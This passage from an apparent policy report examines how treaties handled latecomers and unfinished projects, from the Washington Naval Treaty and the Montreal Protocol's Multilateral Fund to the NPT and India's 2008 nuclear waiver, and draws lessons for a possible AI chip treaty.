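The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty held them to a fixed ratio of tonnage, according to the U.S. Navy. The ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, the three largest navies. When the treaty conference opened in November 1921, U.S. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that these three countries scrap nearly all the capital ships they were building.

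Japan refused to give up the Mutsu, a new battleship that was almost finished. The Japanese delegates argued that it was complete, so a ban on unfinished ships should not apply. The Americans and British disagreed. They also had a military reason to object, since the Mutsu carried 16-inch guns, the largest on any battleship. Only two other ships in service had them, one Japanese and one American, and Britain had none.

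Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, reports that the three delegations settled the matter by letting each country have more new ships. Japan kept Mutsu, and the United States could finish Colorado and West Virginia, which were over 90 percent complete. Britain had no comparable ships to finish, so it was allowed to build two new ones. In return, the three countries agreed to scrap more of their older ships.

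The final limits were 5 percent higher than those in Hughes's opening plan.

| Capital ships, tons | Hughes's plan | Final treaty | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 | 25,000 |
| Britain | 500,000 | 525,000 | 25,000 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | 1,365,000 | 65,000 |

France and Italy received 175,000 tons each.

Japan's insistence on one ship, Mutsu, thus raised its own limit by 15,000 tons and its two rivals' limits by 25,000 tons each, because the fixed ratio allowed each rival 5 tons for every 3 of Japan's. The total increase of 65,000 tons was nearly twice Mutsu's displacement of about 34,000.

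Navy General Board, another naval history site, counts five more battleships than Hughes first proposed and attributes all five to the dispute over Mutsu. The total number of ships did not rise, because the three navies gave up seven older ones in exchange, but the replacements were bigger and much better armed. The two American ships displaced 32,600 tons each, while the two they replaced displaced 20,000 each, a gain of about 25,000 tons that would not have counted under a treaty that limited only the number of ships.

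The conference also shows why a contract is weak evidence of a real project. Britain had warships on order in November 1921, but Navy General Board reports a consensus among historians that some of those orders were formalised a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. These orders would have satisfied a rule that required only a contract before the treaty's adoption. They would have failed a requirement like the one in Article 2(6), for legislation more than eight months before adoption.

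A fixed ratio is more dangerous when the latecomer is small. Suppose the treaty lets the imaginary producer that makes 5 units finish a plant for 8 more. If the producer that makes 95 insists on keeping its 95 percent share, it must receive another 152 units, and the total rises from 100 to 260. Negotiators who want to allow for a half-built factory should therefore set limits in units of output rather than in shares.

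The Montreal Protocol had no such ratio, and its ceiling of 0.5 kilograms per person let negotiators refuse the same favour to the United States, Japan and Western Europe on neutral grounds. Those countries also had less reason to ask for it, because a rival's refrigerant plant is not a threat in the way a rival's battleship is.

### Chip imports tied to construction

A 2026 trade arrangement between the United States and Taiwan links a chip quota to factories under construction, although not to limit production. A company building chip factories in the United States can reportedly import chips tariff-free, up to 2.5 times the capacity it is building. For example, a company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers tariff-free.

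Under this trade rule, a company that exceeds the quota can still make as many chips as it likes, and can still sell them in the United States if it pays the tariff.

The purpose is also nearly the opposite of Article 2(6)'s. The Montreal negotiators wanted no new CFC plants and gave credit only for those already under way, whereas the American government wants new chip factories and lets a company earn a larger quota by starting one. In both cases, officials must estimate how much an unfinished plant will produce, and the owner gains from a high estimate. With a multiplier of 2.5, each wafer of overstated capacity lets the owner import two and a half more wafers tariff-free.

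## What did the Multilateral Fund pay for, and did it work?

A latecomer that gets ten more years to run its plants must still pay to close them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol made no specific promise of money or technology for this, and China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund.

Zhao and Ortolano describe two Chinese objections that a delay could not remove. The chemical ministry expected foreign suppliers of CFC substitutes to take its factories' customers. The State Planning Commission thought China had neither the money nor the technology to replace CFCs. Ten years of growth would have made both problems worse.

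The Chinese ministries agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed aid. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund at the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, and lobbied for it together with India. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage to the ozone layer and should pay for most of the repair. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed a three-year trial from 1991 to 1993. The members adopted an interim fund in London in June 1990 and made it permanent in 1992.

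### How the Fund works

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, developed countries contribute to the Fund according to the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its own budget, and the money must be additional to other aid. The Fund can make grants or cheap loans. When the United States raised the idea of more lending in 1999, Canada proposed that no recipient government should have to take on extra official debt.

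The Fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new production line anyway. If a line that uses CFCs costs $1 million and one that does not costs $1.4 million, the incremental cost is $400,000. The members keep a list of the kinds of cost that qualify, but each sum is negotiable, which is why the treaty includes the word "agreed". Foreign-owned firms generally do not qualify. Chinese officials made small foam companies that had moved from Hong Kong to Guangzhou stop using CFCs without help from the Fund.

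An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the spending. Recipients have real influence over these decisions. In 1999, China and India both sat on the six-country subgroup that drew up the agreements to close their own CFC factories, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). The full membership sets the budget, by consensus if possible. If consensus fails, the budget needs two thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developed and the developing countries, so neither group can outvote the other.

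To get money, a country first writes a national programme that sets out its policies, the office responsible and its plan for collecting data. The Committee approved China's in March 1993. By November 1999 it had approved 108 programmes, covering 92 percent of the CFCs and halons that developing countries made.

At first the Fund paid for one factory at a time, which did not stop other factories from expanding. In 1996 China produced 94 percent more ozone-depleting chemicals than the target in its national programme, and consumed 65 percent more than the target. More than 1,000 small foam makers had received nothing, and many of them had never heard of the Fund or any limit on CFCs.

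In 1995 the Fund's staff introduced a different method, which China first used for halons in 1998. The Committee approves a plan for a whole industry and releases the money each year if the country meets its targets for that industry. This gives the government a reason to watch every producer, including those that get no grant. Chinese companies competed for the money each year by proposing how much they would cut and at what cost, and those with the lowest cost per kilogram won contracts, according to the World Bank (2014), which ran the programme.

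The prospect of larger grants also gave Chinese industrial ministries a reason to overstate how much their industries consumed. Until 1997 these ministries supplied the national figures, and the environment agency could not check them. China's limit under the freeze depended on its consumption in 1995–97, so overstated figures may have raised that limit even if no factory made an extra tonne.

### Duties that depend on payment

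The London meeting also wrote the recipients' side of the bargain into three paragraphs of the treaty's Article 5, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). Under Article 5(5), developing countries' ability to meet the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer.

Under Article 5(6), a country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the Secretariat. The members must consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until then, Article 5(7) bars non-compliance proceedings against that country over that failure.

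This is weaker than a right to stop complying when the money stops, because the country gets only a temporary reprieve, and permanent relief needs the same double majority as other decisions about the Fund. But the donors cannot dismiss the complaint with their votes alone.

China set a similar condition in 1996, when it said it would meet its obligations if it received enough money and technology. It had some reason to worry, because in December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. By November 1999 donors had paid $858 million of the $983 million they had pledged for 1991–98, a 13 percent shortfall. Some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified.

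The uncertainty seems to have made China move faster. Officials told Zhao they wanted to phase out the chemicals well before the deadlines, partly because they feared donors would lose interest and stop paying.

### Money or the threat to trade?

Between 1997 and 2001, Zhao interviewed officials in several Beijing ministries, local environmental officials, factory managers, and World Bank and UN staff involved in the Chinese programme. Zhao and Ortolano conclude from these interviews and official documents that the Fund was the "dominant incentive" for China to join and comply. They say that China's wish to look like a responsible country and the environment agency's wish for more power also mattered, but less. By 1999 the agency's office for Fund projects had more than 40 employees, while the agency itself had about 200.

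Those interviews may be biased, because the officials had a strong incentive to emphasise how much the Fund's money mattered. Many of them worked for bodies that handled it, and China was still negotiating for more.

The main rival explanation is the treaty's trade restrictions. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also agreed to draw up a list of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member was exempt only if it proved that it already obeyed the treaty's main limits. To qualify, a developing country had to follow the rich countries' timetable, without the ten-year delay given to developing countries that joined.

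These rules split the Chinese government. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised household refrigerator makers, wanted to join because its factories would otherwise lose export markets. China also still imported a large part of the CFCs it used, and members would have had to cut off that supply if China stayed out.

The timing suggests that the Fund did more than the trade restrictions to bring China into the treaty, but it is not conclusive. The restrictions were already in the 1987 treaty, and Chinese ministries worried about them when they began assessing it that year, yet China held out until the London meeting promised money. But the restrictions had barely begun to take effect by then, so nobody can say how long China would have held out against them. Most likely, the trade rules made staying outside expensive, while the Fund eased the concerns of ministries that thought joining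 was expensive too.

The pesticide methyl bromide shows the limits of both funding and trade restrictions. China had to ratify the 1992 amendments controlling it to get more money for demonstration projects on it, and in 1997 the members also banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not ratified. China eventually ratified, but it had still not done so when Zhao and Ortolano published their study in 2003, because the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected. Substitutes existed abroad, but nobody had tested them thoroughly on Chinese farms. For refrigerators, by contrast, the light industry ministry could argue that switching would do little harm as long as substitutes were available.

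The parties can also use trade restrictions against members. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first time they had done so to any member, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

### Paying producers to close

In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay the two largest CFC producers in the developing world to shut down.

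| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | March 1999 | November 1999 |
| Payment over ten years | $150 million | $82 million |
| Annual CFC output at the time | about 50,000 tonnes | about 23,000 tonnes |
| Payment per tonne of annual output | about $3,000 | about $3,600 |
| What had to close | all CFC production | all CFC production and, eventually, HCFC production |

India bargained for four years over its price. According to India Environment Portal's *To fix the hole*, India first asked for $250 million, while the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. By the final meeting in Beijing, India had come down to $101 million and the developed countries were offering $59 million. They settled on $82 million, which is close to the midpoint and less than half the World Bank's estimate, so "agreed" incremental costs can differ greatly from what an outside expert would calculate.

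Analysts in India considered this a good deal because it paid more per tonne than China's. But India also promised to close its HCFC plants eventually, so the two prices are not strictly comparable.

The Fund paid CFC producers, which in India were four companies, to keep within a national production ceiling that fell to zero by 2010. edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs* gives the 1999 ceiling as 22,588 tonnes, which was almost exactly what India was already making.

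Both countries already had to end production by 2010, so the donors were mostly paying for compliance. China did finish early. On 1 July 2007 it shut five of its last six CFC plants, according to the World Bank's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007), after closing 31 CFC and halon factories in earlier years. Its CFC output fell from 55,000 tonnes in 1998 to about 550 tonnes, all for inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases.

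The CFC agreement was part of a larger programme covering ten industries, for which the Fund gave China $440 million between 1997 and 2013. By the end, China had eliminated more than 100,000 tonnes of annual production and 110,000 tonnes of annual consumption. Inspectors certified that companies had dismantled their old equipment.

A later agreement shows how such payments can reward owners for building too much. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reported that in 2013 the Committee offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production and retire surplus capacity that it was not using. Closing an idle plant has some value, since its owner could otherwise restart it.

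That agreement also barred any plant that received money from switching to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals. The treaty does not count chemicals used up this way as production, so without the condition a company could have taken the money and kept its plant running.

The unit of payment also matters. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a separate UN scheme that gave carbon credits for cutting emissions, chemical factories could earn credits by burning HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas they produced as a by-product. Some deliberately made more of it to burn (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). The Fund's closure agreements avoided this problem because they fixed the total payment in advance and tied it to a falling ceiling.

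### The return of CFC-11

Eight years after the final deadline, it emerged that somebody was making CFCs again.

In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and European universities reported in *Nature* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was falling only half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2013, give or take 5,000, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

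Old equipment could not plausibly explain so much gas. The treaty's technical panel calculated that releasing that much would require disposing of 13 million extra large refrigerators a year, according to Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China’s commitment to global treaty*. The estimated emissions equal almost a quarter of China's CFC output at its 1998 peak. Actual production may have been higher, because foam holds some of the gas for years.

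The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then bought and tested chemicals from Chinese suppliers and found CFC-11 in the mixtures that companies use to make rigid foam. It estimated that this industry was emitting 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, enough to explain most of the increase. China's delegates first called the accusations baseless, but by November 2018 they described their own monitoring system as "extremely weak".

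Foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheap. Tougher building standards had raised demand for insulation, while the treaty's limits on HCFCs were reducing supplies of the usual substitute, HCFC-141b, and pushing up its price. The limits on HCFCs therefore helped undo some of what the earlier limits on CFCs had achieved.

Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and discovered two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes between them. China later put the number of illegal plants at three, all small and underground. Subsequent atmospheric studies traced more than half of the extra emissions to eastern China, but the source of the remainder is unknown because few monitoring stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

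The 30 tonnes are hard to reconcile with emissions of more than 10,000 tonnes a year. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, or the producers had stopped and left after the news broke in May. Yang sees no sign of a widespread return to CFC production, and points out that the roughly 50 licensed makers of ozone-depleting chemicals work under quotas and frequent inspection. There is no evidence that any factory the Fund had paid to close restarted.

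The paid closures therefore seem to have lasted, but they did not keep CFC-11 off the market. The Fund had paid the known producers to close, and small workshops could replace them when the price was high enough. Replacing closed producers would be much harder in advanced chipmaking. China's regulators also focused on the large chemical producers rather than the small foam companies that were buying CFC-11, and officials had neither the equipment nor the procedures to test for a chemical they thought was gone.

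China ran a second inspection campaign in 2019, gave its inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to whistleblowers. It also began to monitor carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and in 2024 it substantially raised the penalties. Emissions fell sharply, and the ozone layer's recovery was not substantially delayed. The other members never formally blamed China or penalized it.

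Detection has improved less. The treaty relies on figures that governments report themselves, and outsiders had to discover the problem. In 2024 the members approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new monitoring stations, but in November 2026 they failed to agree on the terms for host countries. Measured levels of HFC-23 in the atmosphere also do not match reported emissions.

### The 2026 replenishment

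Japan warned in 2018 that it might become difficult to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. Donors did not cut their support at first. In October 2023 the members agreed on just under $1 billion for 2024–26, the largest sum in the Fund's history.

The treaty's technical panel first estimated that the fund would need $1.282–1.755 billion for 2027–29. By November 2026 it had lowered the estimate to $1.230–1.692 billion, allAfrica reported. At a meeting in Kigali that ended early on 7 November, the members agreed on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat confirmed four days later.

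Only $360 million of that is new contributions. The other $335 million is left over from earlier years. The total is about 30 percent less than the total for 2024–26 and 57 percent of the panel's lowest estimate.

Donors had been questioning the size of the budget since July. Australia and the United States said that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large amounts unspent. The $335 million carried over gives these claims some support, although slow projects can also leave money unspent.

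The donors also objected that the panel had calculated the cost of cutting HFCs from each country's baseline rather than from its actual use. Developing countries' HFC baselines include the extra 65 percent of their HCFC baselines, so many of these countries probably use far less than their limits allow and have less to cut than the panel assumed. The panel had also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would join, which it admitted was optimistic.

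China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the budget to match the panel's estimate. The Secretariat calls the final package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of growing needs. The next three years include some of the most expensive work so far, because developing countries must end nearly all HCFC production by 2030 and Group 1 countries must make their first HFC cut in 2029. If the money runs out, a country that misses its limit could be the first to make serious use of Article 5(6).

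## What did states without nuclear weapons get from the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while all other members must do without them for as long as they stay in the treaty. In return, the other members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The Montreal Protocol gave latecomers time and money but eventually required every member to stop making CFCs, whereas the NPT sets no common end date for nuclear weapons.

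### The 1967 cut-off

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested a bomb in October 1964.

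The cutoff date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush out a test to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. A country with a complete design and a bomb under construction had the same status as one that had never considered building one, because the treaty made no allowance for unfinished work.

The NPT is harsher on latecomers than an ordinary freeze, and much gentler on the five states that already had nuclear weapons. It bars latecomers from having any, but sets no limit on the size of the five existing arsenals.

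A state that missed the cutoff date also cannot qualify as a weapon state later unless the treaty is amended. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the 191 members, including all five weapon states and every treaty member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Any one of the five can therefore block a change. No latecomer has become a recognized weapon state, but some states have given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its own and joined the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

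The members without nuclear weapons had one good chance to reopen the bargain. The treaty's original 25-year term ended in 1995, when a majority could extend it for fixed periods or indefinitely. Fixed periods would have let these members ask at every renewal what the five nuclear states had done about disarmament, but the members chose to extend the treaty indefinitely. A dissatisfied state can still take the drastic step of withdrawing, on three months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

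### What the treaty offered in return

Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But the treaty has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. It does not specify who must pay for a reactor or what it should cost, and a country that cannot find a willing seller has nowhere to appeal.

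Article V went further and promised members without weapons a finished product, nuclear explosions for civil engineering, so that they would not need devices of their own. Some engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig harbours and canals this way. The price was to exclude the cost of research and development, but the plan was never carried out.

Under Article VI, every member must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target for either.

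The obligations on the other side are much more exact.

| | Five weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them and build more | May not make or receive any |
| IAEA inspection | Not required by the treaty | Required for all peaceful nuclear material |
| Timetable | "At an early date" | Inspection agreement within about two years |
| Veto over amendments | Each has one | Only while on the IAEA's board |

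Some of the promises that persuaded states to sign were not in the treaty's text. According to *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Washington and Moscow won over key states partly by pledging that no country beyond the five nuclear powers would get the bomb. They also offered protection against nuclear threats, which helped persuade Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia to join. An ally that relied on American protection gave up much less by signing than a state that had to defend itself.

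### Limits on enrichment and reprocessing

The right to peaceful technology is hardest to honour when the same machines can make a weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises this to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and the same centrifuges can raise it to about 90 percent for a bomb. A reprocessing plant recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon.

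A country could therefore build either plant legally, run it for years under inspection, then withdraw from the treaty and make weapons. This is called breakout, and MIRI's draft AI treaty would address it by limiting chip production. As a partial remedy for the nuclear case, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, proposed that the UN Security Council declare in advance that withdrawal by a state already found in violation is a threat to peace. The declaration would also require the state to return the equipment and material it acquired as a member.

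The NPT doesn't ban either kind of plant. The main restrictions come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries that formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974 and had 48 members by 2013. Its guidelines are political commitments about what members will sell, so they don't stop a country from developing its own technology.

The group agreed on detailed terms for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology in June 2011. Hibbs (2011), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the terms as a compromise with states that feared discrimination by the few countries that do nearly all commercial fuel processing. Those few countries already had their plants, so they would have lost little under even the strictest rule.

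The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) reproduces the terms. A buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, have no outstanding serious breach of its inspection obligations, control its own exports, and meet standards for safety and security. Its government must promise the seller's government that it will never use the plant for explosives. The buyer must also accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers, or have an adequate regional arrangement until it does. All states that meet these criteria are "eligible".

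However, an eligible state can buy much less than Article IV seems to promise. If an enrichment technology was already working on a significant scale by 31 December 2008, the seller should withhold, as far as practicable, the know-how for designing and making the machines, and supply the plant on terms that "do not permit or enable replication". The seller should also try to design the plant so that it cannot enrich uranium beyond 20 percent.

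Companies from different countries may still develop newer technology together and share the know-how among themselves. But once they are ready to deploy a prototype, the same restriction applies to any plant they sell to an outsider. A latecomer does best to join such a venture at the start, if the other partners will accept it. Under the guidelines, sellers should also encourage plants with foreign or multinational participation as an alternative to national ones.

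The suppliers were more lenient toward deals already under way. Their general rule is to sell nuclear goods to a non-weapon state only if it lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material, but the rule exempts contracts drawn up by 3 April 1992. A supplier that adopts the guidelines later may also carry out contracts drawn up before it adopted them. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's construction allowance, this exemption has no completion deadline.

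### Japan's exception

Several states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium, including Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil. Japan is the only one with the full set of fuel plants, according to the profile *Japan* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Six states have civilian reprocessing programmes, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that all but Japan have nuclear weapons.

Japan benefited from starting early, not from any exception in the treaty or the guidelines. Its enrichment plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu, opened in 1997 with centrifuges developed in Japan, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Its reprocessing technology came largely from France, but Japan had bought it well before the suppliers tightened their terms in 2011, and by then it had little need to buy what they were restricting.

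The exception has had little commercial value so far, and permission to build was evidently not the main obstacle. The enrichment plant has seven cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, each able to supply about one large reactor, but only one was running in early 2026. Japan still imports most of its enrichment. Completion of its reprocessing plant, also at Rokkasho, has been postponed 27 times, and the government now wants it finished by March 2027, according to *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

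Japan has accumulated about 44 tonnes of plutonium. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, around four fifths of it is in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so even the part in Japan could in principle supply more than 1,000 bombs.

Other governments accept this partly because Japan has been a cooperative member. The Carnegie Endowment calls Japan's compliance with inspections "exemplary", and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) says that all of the country's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards. The commission also says that Japan holds no plutonium without a specific purpose and intends to reduce its stock. It is hard to believe that all 44 tonnes have a specific purpose, and a less trusted country would probably have faced much more pressure to get rid of such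 a stock.

### Fuel banks

Countries without enrichment plants worry that a supplier might cut off their fuel for political reasons. A fuel bank is meant to remove that reason for building their own plants. The IAEA's bank, at a metals factory in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA says could power a large city for three years.

A country can get this uranium only if it has lost its normal supply in exceptional circumstances and failed to find any other. It must accept full IAEA inspection and have no inspection problem before the agency's board. It must pay the full cost of replacing what it takes, and may use the uranium only to make fuel for power reactors. It cannot enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

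The country need not give up anything in exchange. The IAEA states that the bank does not affect members' right to build their own fuel plants. This made the bank easier for latecomers to accept, but it also lets a government rely on the bank and still build a plant.

The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank opened in December 2019, and the company that runs the site says no country has asked for fuel, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That may be because the ordinary market has worked well. The bank would be little comfort to a government that expects trouble with the inspectors, since a dispute with them could cut it off from both its usual suppliers and the bank. The stock would also fuel only one large reactor for about three years, so it could not supply several countries through a long embargo.

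### India's waiver

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cutoff for counting as a weapon state. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use only. India had never signed the NPT and could not join it without giving up its weapons. Suppliers responded by refusing nuclear trade with India. By 2008, the United States had withheld nuclear exports for 30 years and most other suppliers had done so for 15, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008).

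President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced in July 2005 that they wanted to end this isolation. The suppliers' group decides by consensus, so any one of its 45 members could have stopped them. It agreed on 6 September 2008, after 76 hours of deliberations, according to Pacific Forum (2019), a think tank.

The waiver exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear material to inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) noted that India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under inspection. India had also promised to tighten its export controls, refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

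| | Ordinary non-weapon member | India after the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | Keeps them, with no limit on number |
| Inspection | All nuclear material | Civilian plants only |
| Foreign reactors and fuel | Yes | Yes, for inspected civilian plants |
| Foreign enrichment and reprocessing plants | Eligible if it meets the criteria | Not eligible since 2011, as a non-member |

The last row shows that the suppliers later withdrew part of what they had given India. In 2008 they said only that such sales to India would remain subject to their guidelines, but in 2011 they made NPT membership a condition.

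India still gained a great deal. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of "the technology denial regime". A uranium shortage had reduced the amount of electricity India's reactors produced. In February 2009, India arranged to import 2,000 tonnes of uranium from Russia and buy six more Russian reactors.

Supporters of the U.S.-India nuclear deal argued that it brought a responsible nuclear power closer to the rules and gave it reasons to guard its technology. American officials also wanted a strong partner to balance China. The Carnegie Endowment objected that India was getting many of a weapon state's rights under the treaty without any of the responsibilities. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* adds that a UN resolution already obliged India to control its exports, so the suppliers were rewarding India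 for something it already had to do.

According to the essay, imported fuel for civilian reactors could also free India's own uranium for military use. India kept eight reactors exempt from inspection and could extract plutonium for weapons from their used fuel. The suppliers could have asked India to stop producing material for weapons, or to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. But the Bush administration had told its negotiators not to constrain India's strategic capabilities, and it consulted other governments only after the main terms were settled.

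Many of those governments disliked the terms but wanted India's business. Germany did not want India to pass over German companies for state contracts, and Sweden hoped to sell it weapons. Diplomats and legislators from smaller countries said their governments would have backed Germany if it had held out for more. The consensus rule gave each government a veto, but none was willing to use it alone.

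Critics feared that the nuclear deal with India would lead other latecomers to expect similar treatment. In July 2008 an American told a North Korean diplomat that North Korea could not have a promised nuclear plant until it disarmed. "You did it for India," the diplomat replied. Some Iranians said privately that the world would eventually accept their enrichment programme too, because Iran was also an important country. One unnamed state with nuclear ambitions put off accepting the Additional Protocol out of dismay at the deal.

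These are anecdotes from private conversations, and two of them show only that the waiver was a convenient argument, because North Korea had already tested a bomb in 2006 and Iran was already enriching uranium. The third is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but it relies on one official's account. No further state has acquired nuclear weapons since 2008. India's route was also unattractive to copy, because it took 34 years and required a market that exporters badly wanted to enter.

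The essay recommends that the suppliers publish criteria under which Pakistan and Israel, the other two states that never signed, could also qualify for trade. Pakistan would then have a reason to change its policies. As things stood, it could conclude that exceptions depended on friendship with Washington.

### Did the bargain hold?

More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, and nine have them today, far fewer than negotiators in the 1960s expected. By that measure the treaty looks like a success, but alliances, cost and public opinion also held states back, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

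*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains the result with a game theory model that combines two familiar views of the treaty, as a fair bargain and as a cartel of the powerful. Suppose ten countries could build a bomb. Eight prefer a world with few nuclear states and will hold back if they expect the others to do the same. Two want a bomb regardless. If nobody intervenes, those two build one, their neighbours lose confidence, and more countries follow. If the superpowers force the two to stop, the other eight comply voluntarily, and the superpowers don't have to force all ten, which would take too many resources.

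The superpowers also had to work together, because if only one had restrained its allies, the other could have gained an advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that both became willing to cooperate because nuclear weapons had made France and China much more difficult allies. They find evidence of collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, including in data on how the superpowers treated states that failed to join or comply. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

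The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts their account of its origins. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews, he argues that the superpowers cooperated mainly because the Soviet Union had caught up in the arms race and each could now destroy the other. He adds that Moscow's chief worry was a West German bomb rather than trouble with China. Julia Macdonald finds the model convincing for the Cold War but asks who would handle enforcement if the United States lost interest, and whether China would cooperate as the Soviet Union did.

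If Coe and Vaynman are right, the main benefit for most members was that their neighbours also went without nuclear weapons. That would help explain why so many states signed a treaty with such loose promises on technology and disarmament. It would also explain why the treaty had little to offer India, which already faced a nuclear-armed China when the text was written.

Many members nevertheless took Article VI seriously, and think the five weapon states have not honored it. Those states can reply that the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. But New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, has expired with no successor, and China is building up its nuclear forces.

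### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty roughly every five years. They met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022.

The immediate cause was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw there was no consensus and never put the text forward.

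The disarmament section was already weak by then. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five weapon states, which disagreed about nearly everything else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals and rely less on nuclear weapons. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of powerful states cooperating to protect their position, although that account is about stopping the spread of weapons, not disarmament.

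The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first and last drafts, including calls for a successor to New START, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle answered the main objection to the extension, and the five states would not repeat it even in a document with no legal force.

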